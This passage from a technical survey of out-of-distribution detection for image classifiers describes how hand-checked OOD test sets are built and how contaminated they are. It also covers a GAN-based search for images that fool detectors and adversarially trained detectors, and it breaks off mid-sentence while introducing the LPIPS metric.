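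These results support adding generated outliers to a small or narrow collection of real ones, but give little reason to replace a large, varied collection with them. Even the Cityscapes detector trained only on generated features relied on real outliers, because Kong and Ramanan chose its checkpoint using ten photographs with labelled unknown objects.

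## How hand-made out-of-distribution test sets are built

To measure how much a classifier benefits from training on outliers of any kind, researchers need a separate set of OOD images. Most take these from existing datasets, but a few groups have built test sets by checking photographs one at a time.

### Pairing two existing datasets

The simplest test pairs the classifier's own dataset with an unrelated one. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, researchers often use SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. CIFAR-10 has no digit classes, so every SVHN image counts as OOD, and nobody has to collect or label anything. Other pairings need more care. Zhang and colleagues also test CIFAR classifiers on photographs of places, and they had to remove 1,305 whose content overlapped with CIFAR classes.

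Pairing is a problem because the two datasets usually differ in appearance as well as in their classes. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) point out that a detector can identify some OOD sets from their local statistics alone, without recognising any object.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) ran seven detectors on untrained copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with random weights. These networks had learned nothing about the classes, so the AUROC should have been about 0.5 for any collection of images. Instead, the detectors ranked blurred photographs as less familiar than ordinary ones and noisy photographs as more familiar.

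As classifiers improved, scores on many pairings approached the maximum. SVHN classifiers trained on real outliers had already reached an average FPR95 of 0.1%. The same has happened with ImageNet-1k, the standard thousand-class version of ImageNet. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues tested eight classifiers on photographs of plants from the website iNaturalist, using the best of 21 detectors for each. FPR95 was 31.4% for ResNet-50 but between 0.8% and 1.7% for the seven newer classifiers, so the test can barely distinguish them. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that scores have also saturated on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, two small subsets of ImageNet that researchers test against each other, because the subsets have so few classes.

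### ImageNet-O and the bias of selecting against one model

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O to be difficult. They started with the full ImageNet, often called ImageNet-21k, and removed the images in ImageNet-1k. The remaining photographs look similar to the removed ones because they were collected in the same way. The researchers then kept the photographs that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet-1k class. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked out clear images by eye. Building ImageNet-O and a companion set of difficult in-distribution images took several months.

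The resulting set has 2,000 photographs, including one of a Tyrannosaurus that resembles the known class "triceratops". Like ConfGAN, the method looks for OOD images that a classifier is confident about, but it searches real photographs instead of generating images.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored detectors by AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of rejected images that are OOD, recall is the share of OOD images that the detector rejects, and AUPR summarises precision over all levels of recall. They mixed the 2,000 OOD images with 10,000 in-distribution images from 200 ImageNet classes. A detector that rejects images at random has a precision of 2,000/12,000, so chance is 16.7%. A detector that used only ResNet-50's confidence scored 16.2%, slightly below chance.

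Choosing test images that one classifier gets wrong makes that classifier look worse than it is. Suppose two classifiers are each overconfident about 10% of OOD photographs, but their mistakes are unrelated. On a test set containing only the first classifier's mistakes, the first has a 100% error rate and the second a 10% error rate, although they are equally good. This gap shrinks as the classifiers share more mistakes.

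The networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested made many of the same mistakes on ImageNet-O. AlexNet, SqueezeNet and ResNet-18, which are older or smaller than ResNet-50, all scored between 15.2% and 15.5%. The best network, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, reached only 24.8%. ImageNet-O therefore exposed a general weakness, even though its images were selected using one model.

The bias may matter more for newer classifiers. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, ImageNet-O was the second hardest of eleven older test sets for ResNet-50, but only the seventh hardest for EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier they tested. EVA02-L also had an advantage because its developers had trained it on ImageNet-21k, so its training data probably included many of the ImageNet-O photographs with their correct labels. Hendrycks and colleagues had advised against such training for this reason.

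### How much of a test set is really OOD

For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each of the popular test sets for ImageNet-1k. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed an object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background, and left out unclear cases.

Some contamination comes from the choice of classes. The Places test set, for example, includes hayfields, but "hay" is an ImageNet class. In other cases the class is new, but the photographs also show objects from ImageNet classes. The Textures set has a category called "striped", and many of its pictures show zebras.

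The table shows these contamination rates alongside later results for EVA02-L, again using the best of 21 detectors. The last column uses only the images that Bitterwolf and colleagues had confirmed as OOD.

| Test set | Contaminated | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
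| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Cleaning cut FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2% on average. It also moved ImageNet-O from seventh to fourth hardest of the eleven sets for EVA02-L, so contamination in the other sets explains part of ImageNet-O's apparent drop in difficulty.

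The measured FPR95 is a weighted average of two acceptance rates:

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,f + c\,a$$

Here $c$ is the contaminated share of the test set, $f$ is the detector's FPR95 on the truly OOD images, and $a$ is the share of contaminated images the detector accepts. If the contaminated images are as easy to recognise as ordinary in-distribution images, $a$ is 0.95, because the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

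For Species, $c$ is 0.57, so a perfect detector would have a measured FPR95 of 0.57 × 0.95, or 54%. A detector with a true FPR95 of 20% would measure 63%, and one with 40% would measure 71%. The second detector makes twice as many real errors, but its measured FPR95 is less than 9 points higher.

In practice, $a$ is often well below 0.95. With the EVA02-L figures, the formula gives an $a$ of about 0.59 for Species and 0.36 for Places. These are rough estimates, because the best detector can differ between the full and cleaned versions and each cleaned sample has fewer than 200 images. But they suggest that even a strong classifier misses many of the familiar objects, some of which are partly hidden or in the background.

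A classifier that gets better at recognising such objects can therefore score worse on the test. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it. ImageNet has a class for oranges but none for flying foxes. A vision transformer (ViT) recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, and the test counted this as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted this as a correct rejection.

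Cleaning can also change the measured gap between two detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared plain confidence with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from each class's average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. With a ViT, cleaning Species lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for confidence and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance.

Contaminated sets are still used. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested a new detector on ImageNet-O and two cleaner sets, and described the classes in all three as separate from those in the training data.

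### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They argue that a difficult test set has to be checked by hand, because an automatic filter would already have to solve the detection problem. The same argument applies to generated images.

They first chose the classes, using dictionary definitions, Wikipedia and biological classifications. A class had to fall outside every keyword of every ImageNet class. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan, for instance, because ImageNet has a class with the keywords "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*. *Pongo pygmaeus* refers only to the Bornean species, but "orangutan" also covers the Sumatran one. The northern elephant seal qualified because it is not a sea lion.

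They then checked every image themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers. Because a thousand classes are hard to remember, they displayed a ViT's top five predictions beside each image. They removed any image with a partly visible ImageNet object, any unclear case, and any image that didn't show its own class, such as a photograph of animal tracks.

With NINCO, researchers can see which objects a detector gets wrong. The best combination, a ViT with Mahalanobis distance, had an FPR95 of 27.5% averaged over the 64 classes, compared with 51.9% for the same ViT with plain confidence. But the Mahalanobis detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the ViT often took for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it took for bagels. The fur seals can be told apart, since a ViT trained on the ImageNet-21k classes, which include "fur seal", identified 92% of them correctly.

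ViM, which combines features with class scores, was the best detector for this ViT on earlier test sets, but Mahalanobis distance came first on NINCO, and a variant of it rose from sixth to second. NINCO is less contaminated than the earlier sets but also has different classes, so cleaning alone may not explain the change in ranking.

### ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues criticise NINCO for taking images from many sources, because detectors might respond to differences in appearance. Their own set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21k.

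To choose the classes, they used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree from general to specific. They removed every ImageNet-1k class and everything above or below it in the tree. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes the known class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because WordNet does not reliably record how their categories overlap; it does not list cattle under "herbivore", for instance.

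A further rule removed close relatives of known classes. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", so a cat is arguably an unusual animal, not an example of an unknown class. The rule makes the labels clearer but also removes some of the hardest near-OOD images.

Yang and colleagues then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart by eye from those in ImageNet-1k. They dropped "viola", for example, because it looks almost the same as "violin". A final review of the images took 6 hours. If one person did this, they spent about 0.7 seconds on each image on average, which is probably enough to notice a wrong main object but not a familiar object in the background.

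The apparent gains of newer detectors over plain confidence mostly disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues compared eight newer detectors with plain confidence on 13 convolutional networks. On OpenImage-O, the best newer detector, ASH-B, had an average AUROC 5.5 points higher than confidence. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B was 0.3 points lower than confidence, and none of the eight beat confidence by more than 0.9 points.

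Yang and colleagues attribute this to the newer detectors' sensitivity to appearance. In one demonstration, they zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence. But by ViM score, the zoomed-in photograph ranked as more familiar than only 62% of the ImageNet-OOD images, down from 99% for the original.

Differences between the classifiers may explain the apparent conflict with the large gains that Bitterwolf and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. On NINCO, a similar network (a ResNet-50 without extra training data) had an average AUROC of 81.5% with confidence, 81.3% with ViM and 75.8% with Mahalanobis distance. The large gains came from a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, for which Mahalanobis distance raised AUROC from 87.2% to 95.0%.

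### Fi-ImageNet-1k

In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues found OOD images inside ImageNet-1k itself. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 images in the validation set, which researchers use for testing. Its annotators could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes, either because they were unsure or because they thought no class fitted.

Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed these images in three stages. First, two trained annotators judged each image independently, with access to a description from GPT-5.4, reverse image searches, the original label and lists of similar or easily confused ImageNet classes. Next, Rozumnyi and colleagues accepted the verdicts on which both annotators agreed. Finally, a third annotator joined the first two to discuss the remaining images, and they excluded any on which all three could not agree. An image counted as OOD only if it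 showed no ImageNet object anywhere and the annotators could name what it did show.

Only 655 images passed, covering 522 concepts. Another 962 showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The annotators often disagreed with the earlier project, so a single round of expert checking is not always reliable. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as showing no ImageNet class, the annotators confirmed 205, found an ImageNet object in 197 and could not settle the other 72.

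The table gives results for EVA02-L, with the best detector for each set.

| Test set | FPR95 | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | ViM |

Mahalanobis++ rescales the features to a common length before measuring distance, and NECO also uses the features. The choice of detector matters a lot, since the worst of the 21 had an FPR95 of 87.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detector for each test set using the results on that same set, so every figure in the table is a best case.

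The images are hard partly because the people who built ImageNet had already mistaken each one for a member of a known class. Some show close relatives of that class, such as a tayra labelled "weasel", and others have a looser resemblance, such as a small waterfall labelled "valley". Fi-ImageNet-1k is therefore a collection of human mistakes, much as ImageNet-O is a collection of ResNet-50's mistakes, and its 65.0% is not an estimate of how often EVA02-L would accept OOD images in general. The training images were collected in a similar way, so some of the "weasels" used to train the classifier may also have been tayras.

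Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested whether 655 images are enough. If a detector accepts a share $p$ of OOD images, the standard error of its measured FPR95 on $n$ random images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.65$ and $n = 655$, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 69%. As a check, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other test sets. For every set and classifier, the average FPR95 over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the FPR95 on the full set.

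Fi-ImageNet-1k is therefore large enough to show that it is much harder than ImageNet-1K-OOD, the next hardest set, where FPR95 was 48.2%. The top two detectors were never more than 2.8 points apart for any of the eight classifiers, so the set is too small to determine which is best. It also has only 655 images for 522 concepts, too few to give a useful error rate for each concept, whereas NINCO can do so with about 92 images per class.

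### What hand checking buys and costs

Because people have verified what each image shows, researchers can investigate why a detector fails. Rozumnyi and colleagues did this with NegLabel, which compares an image with the names of known classes and with negative labels, the names of other things. Using the image–text model SigLIP2-g and negative labels from WordNet, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 68.9% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. When they replaced those labels with the correct names of the 522 concepts, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. Nobody could deploy that version, since it requires knowing the OOD classes in advance, but the result shows that the model could distinguish most of the images when given the right labels.

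Using real photographs also ensures that the objects exist and could plausibly appear in front of a camera. But tests built only from photographs can miss simple failures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a malfunctioning camera might produce. The ViT that did well on NINCO accepted every white image as in-distribution when they used ViM as the detector.

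The main drawback is the labour. Annotators have to check the whole photograph for objects from any of a thousand familiar classes, and careful checking yields few images. Two annotators had to examine nearly four candidates for every image that entered Fi-ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-OOD is almost 50 times as large, but each of its images received much less attention.

The choice of classes is also uneven. More than half of NINCO's classes are species, animals make up 58% of Fi-ImageNet-1k, and ImageNet-OOD has no living things. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose NINCO's classes at random, and say there is no way to sample randomly from everything a classifier might encounter.

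This can change which classifier looks better. On NINCO, EVA02-L and another large model, DINOv3-7B, had similar FPR95s of 16.9% and 18.1%. On ImageNet-OOD, they had 18.8% and 38.4%. Part of that gap may be because EVA02-L was trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of the ImageNet-OOD photographs, but the two sets also test very different things.

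## Searching a GAN for images that fool a particular detector

A test set may contain a thousand photographs of cats but not every combination of fur colour, eye colour and pose, so a detector that rejects all thousand may still accept another cat. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) look for such failures with a method called Evaluation-via-Generation. They train a GAN on an existing OOD dataset, then search for the latent vectors that produce the images a particular detector scores as most familiar.

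### What the search can vary

Yoon and colleagues tested detectors trained to recognise CIFAR-10 images as in-distribution. For OOD images they used SVHN, which contains house numbers, and CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits. A GAN trained on either dataset should produce only images like those in it, so none should show any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

The GAN was StyleGAN2, which can produce realistic photographs. Each of its latent vectors had 64 numbers and lay on a sphere of radius 1. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 numbers, so the search space is much smaller than the space of all images, and most of the images it excludes are meaningless static.

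For comparison, Yoon and colleagues also searched two simpler spaces of edits to a real OOD photograph. One uses five numbers to define an affine transform, which can rotate, shift, enlarge or slant the photograph. The other uses four numbers to change its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

### The adversarial distribution

Let $f(x)$ be the detector's score for an image, with higher scores for less familiar images. The goal is to find the latent vector $z$ whose image $G(z)$ has the lowest score. Yoon and colleagues turn this into a sampling problem by defining a probability distribution over latent vectors, which they call the adversarial distribution:

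$$p_f(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-f(G(z))/T}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The lower an image's score, the more probable its latent vector, and the temperature $T$ sets how much more probable. Yoon and colleagues rescale each detector's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on CIFAR-10 images, and set $T$ to 1. An image that scores 3 lower than another is then about 20 times ($e^3$) as probable. With $T = 0.1$, it would be about ten trillion times as probable. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the lowest-scoring image, and sampling becomes the same as minimizing the score.

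To draw samples, they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves through the latent space in a chain of small random steps:

1. Start at a random latent vector $z$, generate its image and get the detector's score.
2. Propose a new vector $z'$ by adding random numbers to $z$, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1.
3. Generate the new image and get its score.
4. Move to $z'$ with probability $\min\{1, e^{(f(G(z)) - f(G(z')))/T}\}$, and otherwise stay at $z$.
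5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the lowest-scoring image that the chain visited.

The chain always accepts a move that lowers the score. At $T = 1$, it accepts a move that raises the score by 1 with probability 37%, and one that raises it by 3 with probability 5%. The rule depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, so $Z$ cancels and does not need to be computed.

The appendix contradicts the main text on two points. It swaps the two scores in step 4, which is presumably a misprint because it would steer the chain towards images the detector rejects. It also keeps the last image of each chain instead of the lowest-scoring one, which the main text keeps in line with the stated aim of finding the worst case.

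### Why sample instead of descending

A detector's score usually has many low points across the search space. A local method such as coordinate descent, which changes one number at a time and keeps only improvements, stops at the first low point it reaches. The Metropolis–Hastings chain can leave a low point because it sometimes accepts a worse score. In a comparison using affine transforms of SVHN images, coordinate descent got stuck at local low points, but sampling did not.

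A chain is guaranteed to visit every low point only if it has unlimited steps. Each chain here had 2,000 steps in a 64-dimensional space, so it could miss some. Suppose one generated image in a million scores 5 lower than all the rest. Each such image would be about 150 times as probable as an ordinary one, but in the long run a chain would still spend only 0.015% of its steps on them. Most chains of 2,000 steps would never reach one, though a few out of thousands probably would.

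The search needs only the detector's score for each image, not its weights or gradients, so it can test very different kinds of detector in the same way, including one that someone else runs. But it has to score many images. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 chains of 2,000 steps for each detector, or ten million images. At the speeds they list, scoring that many takes about half an hour for a detector based on classifier confidence and about three days for CSI, the slowest they tested, not counting the time to generate the images.

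### Results on house numbers

The first three detectors tested already fail on SVHN, with AUROCs below 0.1. Earlier work had shown that these detectors treat blurry and nearly uniform images as familiar, and the search found such images.

The main test covered 11 detectors that do well on SVHN. Eight of them had AUROCs between 0.987 and 0.998 on real SVHN images, too close to rank with much confidence. On the images from the GAN search, the AUROCs of the same eight ranged from 0.169 to 0.893. The table shows AUROC for eight of the 11.

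| Detector | Real SVHN | Small pixel changes | Affine | Colour | GAN search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.096 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| SSD | 0.989 | 0.199 | 0.631 | 0.936 | 0.479 |
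| ACET | 0.966 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.868 | 0.425 |
| NAE | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.005 |

CSI and SSD use features learned without class labels. ATOM and ACET train on outliers, as Outlier Exposure does, but first alter the outliers to make them harder to detect. SNGP changes the network so that its features better preserve distances between images. NAE reconstructs each image and treats a large error as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

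CSI did best on SVHN by a wide margin, but it ranked seventh of the 11 detectors on CelebA, where its AUROC fell from 0.890 on real faces to 0.484 after the GAN search. ATOM ranked first on CelebA with 0.771. A detector that does well when the GAN searches for house numbers may therefore still have serious weaknesses on faces.

### MinRank

Yoon and colleagues also report MinRank, the number of CIFAR-10 test images, out of 10,000, that the detector scores as more familiar than the most familiar-looking OOD image. MinRank is 10,000 for a perfect detector and 0 if the detector scores some OOD image as more familiar than every test image.

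| Detector | MinRank, real SVHN | MinRank, GAN search |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | 8,208 | 6,866 |
| ATOM | 6,203 | 1,522 |
| Outlier Exposure | 5,636 | 1,774 |
| SNGP | 2,427 | 0 |
| NAE | 11 | 0 |

The figures for the GAN search are averages over five runs of 1,000 chains each. A threshold strict enough to reject the worst image found for Outlier Exposure would also reject about 82% of real CIFAR-10 images. For CSI, it would reject 31% of them.

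A threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts any OOD image with a rank below 9,500. At that threshold, all 11 detectors accept at least one real SVHN image, even though most of them have AUROCs close to 1.

### Why these AUROCs are not ordinary AUROCs

An ordinary AUROC uses every image in the test set. Here, each chain generates up to 2,000 images and contributes only the worst one. This alone can lower the AUROC dramatically. Suppose 0.1% of a GAN's images fool a detector. The probability that 2,000 independent draws include at least one of them is

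$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

Suppose also that the detector scores these images as more familiar than any CIFAR-10 image and ranks all the others correctly. Its ordinary AUROC would be 0.999. If each test image were instead the one the detector scored as most familiar out of 2,000 random draws, the AUROC would be about 0.14, without any search.

Neighbouring images in a real chain resemble each other, and the chain stays where it is whenever a move is rejected, so it contains less variety than 2,000 random draws. But it also favours familiar-looking images. Comparing the chains with the worst of 2,000 random images from the same GAN would separate the effect of the search from that of picking the worst image. The published results table doesn't include this comparison.

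The AUROC also depends on how long the search runs. All the GAN chains explore the same space, so with enough steps they would all find the same worst image. The AUROC would then equal MinRank divided by 10,000, which for Outlier Exposure would be 0.18 or less, instead of the reported 0.620. The reported figure is therefore between average performance and the true worst case. MinRank is easier to interpret, although a longer or better search could lower it.

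High scores under this test are more informative than low ones. CSI kept an AUROC of 0.893 on house numbers even though only the worst image from each chain counted, so this search rarely found serious failures. NAE's 0.005 is harder to interpret because, under the simple assumptions above, a failure rate of about 0.3% among random images could produce it.

Comparisons between detectors also need care, because setting $T$ to 1 doesn't make the search equally hard on each one. Detectors differ in how many standard deviations apart they place CIFAR-10 and OOD images. When the gap is large, the chain rarely accepts a worse score and behaves more like a local search.

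### What the failures have in common

Because the search produces images, researchers can look for patterns in what fools each detector. The Mahalanobis detector accepted pink and cyan images with high confidence. When Yoon and colleagues searched only over colour changes, it also had the lowest AUROC of the 11 detectors, 0.484 on SVHN and 0.064 on CelebA. Its near-perfect score on real SVHN images is less impressive because 1,000 SVHN images were used to set some of its parameters.

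Among the generated faces, ACET tended to accept those with a particular expression, and SSD consistently accepted blonde white women. Yoon and colleagues found these patterns by looking at the worst images, and they don't give error rates for different kinds of face. The colour result is better supported because a separate search confirmed it.

They then tested whether images found for one detector also fooled others. NAE and the Mahalanobis detector accepted many images found for other detectors. An image was more likely to fool two detectors if they had similar designs, such as Outlier Exposure and ACET, which are both classifiers trained on outliers. Outlier Exposure and CSI, which work very differently, each detected the other's worst images.

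This suggests using two dissimilar detectors and rejecting any image that either one rejects. The pair would stop images found by searching against only one of them. But someone could search against the pair's combined score, and Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging three classifiers only partly protected against an evolutionary search.

### Small pixel changes and simple transforms

Robustness tests for OOD detectors usually make tiny changes to the pixels of an OOD photograph until the detector accepts it. Yoon and colleagues ran such a test, limiting the changes to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes them hard to notice. The test took 20,000 steps per image and, like the GAN search, used only the detector's score.

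Resistance to small pixel changes didn't carry over to generated images. ATOM and ACET, which were trained to handle such changes, kept AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.905 on the altered photographs but fell to 0.616 and 0.425 on the GAN images. SNGP showed the opposite pattern, with 0.096 on the altered photographs and 0.488 on the GAN images. Of the 11 detectors, seven had a lower AUROC on the GAN images and four had a lower AUROC on the altered photographs.

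However, the pixel search has to alter a given photograph to fool the detector, while the GAN search can use any house number that the generator can produce.

Searching over affine transforms was surprisingly effective, given that the search varies only five numbers. It lowered Outlier Exposure's AUROC to 0.751 and SSD's to 0.631. CSI did much better, at 0.940, probably because its training includes similar transforms. As in the pixel test, each chain starts from its own photograph, so these AUROCs reflect how well a detector handles the worst version of each photograph.

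### Is every image the GAN produces OOD?

The method assumes that the GAN never generates an image of a CIFAR-10 object. This is reasonable for SVHN and CelebA, because a generator trained only on house numbers or faces has had little opportunity to learn what a frog or an airplane looks like.

But the search reaches parts of the latent space that ordinary sampling rarely does. Yoon and colleagues found that some of the resulting images looked like noise, which didn't happen with ordinary sampling. They couldn't prevent this, and kept the images because noise is out-of-distribution too.

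The OOD label is still correct for these images, but they are not the plausible variations the method is meant to find. Accepting noise is a real flaw in a detector, but earlier searches over pixels had already exposed the same flaw in classifiers. The reported AUROCs combine results for noise with results for recognisable digits and faces, so it is unclear how much of each drop comes from noise.

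Assuming that every generated image is OOD would be much riskier with near OOD images. Suppose someone trained the GAN on wolves to test a detector that should accept dogs. If one generated image in 10,000 looked like a dog, these images would hardly affect an ordinary test set. But 2,000 random draws would include at least one dog about 18% of the time, and a good detector would rate it the most familiar, so the search would select it. The better the detector, the more of its apparent failures would be correct answers, so someone would have to check the selected images by eye.

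### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

A worst-case result doesn't measure how often a detector fails in ordinary use. One detector might accept 1% of house-number images and another 0.001%, yet both could have a MinRank of 0. For a user who expects only accidental OOD images, the error rate on a representative sample matters more.

An attacker needs only one image that fools the detector. For a detector like NAE, nearly every chain found one, so an attacker could expect to succeed with about 2,000 queries. The attacker would need to see the detector's numerical score and submit digital images directly. Limiting queries or revealing only whether an image was accepted would make the search harder. An attacker could still run the search on their own copy of a similar detector and hope that the resulting image also fools the target.

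Even a perfect result would not guarantee that a detector catches all OOD images, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. The search can find only failures on images that the generator can produce, and an attacker could use images other than house numbers. Gao and colleagues note a related limit of their diffusion method, whose outliers can only be as varied as the pretrained model allows.

### Training a detector to resist attacks

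A defence published the same year uses a GAN during training. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) first attacked existing detectors with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD uses the detector's gradients to change the pixels in many small steps, and after each step it reduces any change that exceeds a fixed limit to that limit. They allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about three times the limit that Yoon and colleagues used. Under this attack, almost all the earlier defences did worse than chance at separating CIFAR-10 images from OOD images.

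Their own detector, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), builds on Kong and Ramanan's OpenGAN. As there, the generator produces features instead of images, and the discriminator serves as the detector. A classifier already trained to resist pixel changes computes the features of real images. The objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{in}}\left[\log \min_{x'} D(F(x'))\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{out}}\left[\log\left(1 - \max_{x'} D(F(x'))\right)\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\right]$$

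Here $F$ computes features, $x'$ is any version of $x$ within the limit on pixel changes, and $\alpha$ weights the real outliers against the generated ones. In the first term, PGD alters each in-distribution image to look as unfamiliar as possible, and the discriminator learns to accept it anyway. In the second, PGD alters real outliers (photographs of food) to look familiar, and the discriminator learns to reject them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues leave the generated features unaltered because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator, and because attacking those features too could make training unstable.

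An appendix to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 detectors under a weaker attack, with changes of up to 4 levels:

| Detector | No attack | In-distribution images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.004 |
| OpenGAN on features | 0.971 | 0.521 | 0.444 | 0.318 |
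| ATD | 0.943 | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.883 |

With pixel changes of up to 8 levels, ATD's AUROC was 0.862 when only the OOD images were attacked and 0.693 when the in-distribution images were attacked too. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, lowered these figures only slightly, to 0.861 and 0.688. ATD is therefore much more robust than the other detectors to small pixel changes, though it does modestly worse on unaltered images.

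It is unknown whether ATD would withstand a search through a GAN. Training on altered images teaches ATD to handle images close to real photographs, but two generated house numbers can differ in almost every pixel. ATOM's drop from 0.992 to 0.616 shows that such training can leave large gaps. ATD's generator is trained to produce features that fool the discriminator, which is closer to what Yoon and colleagues do. But this happens during training and in feature space, so the generator may miss features that a real or generated image could produce. A fair test would run the GAN search against the finished detector. SVHN would be a poor choice of dataset because Azizmalayeri and colleagues used it to select their discriminator.

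### Later work

Recent defences still concentrate on small pixel changes. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) train on altered versions of both in-distribution images and outliers, and add a term intended to limit how much performance drops on unaltered images. They report an average AUROC under attack 7 points higher than the next best method's. In their example, an attacker alters a self-driving car's video feed so that its detector accepts a foggy road as familiar and the car doesn't slow down. Small changes suit that attack because the altered image must still look like the same road.

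Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, report that leading detectors remain highly vulnerable to such attacks. Their remedy, ROSS, needs no retraining. It adds random noise to several copies of an image, scores each copy and takes the median. If the median is high enough for the image to be plausibly in-distribution and the copies' scores agree closely, ROSS raises the image's score further. This could help against a generated image that a detector accepts only because of a detail that noise disrupts. It would probably help less with a broad bias, such as the Mahalanobis detector's tendency to accept pink images, because a little noise doesn't change an image's overall color.

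There is little sign that other researchers have adopted Evaluation-via-Generation. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey of the links between OOD detection and adversarial attacks, describes it as an attack on detectors. Yoon and colleagues planned a public leaderboard, but the 2025 and 2026 defences above were tested for robustness with pixel changes instead. In August 2025, three years after Yoon and colleagues' paper appeared, the computer science bibliography dblp still listed it only as a preprint.

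## Generating a test set from the training data alone

Yoon and colleagues' search needs a GAN trained on an existing OOD dataset, so it can test a detector only on kinds of image that somebody has already collected. Mukhoti and colleagues instead train their GANs on the classifier's own training data, with an objective that pushes the generated images outside that data. One GAN makes near OOD images, and the other makes shifted images, which should keep their class. They report that detectors rank in much the same order on the near OOD images as on hand-made test sets, and conclude that a separate OOD dataset may be unnecessary.

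Their objectives need one number for how alike two images look and another for whether an image shows a known class.

### Measuring how alike two images look

For appearance they use LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance that comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It passes both images through a trained image network and compares the features at each layer. In its simplest form it is

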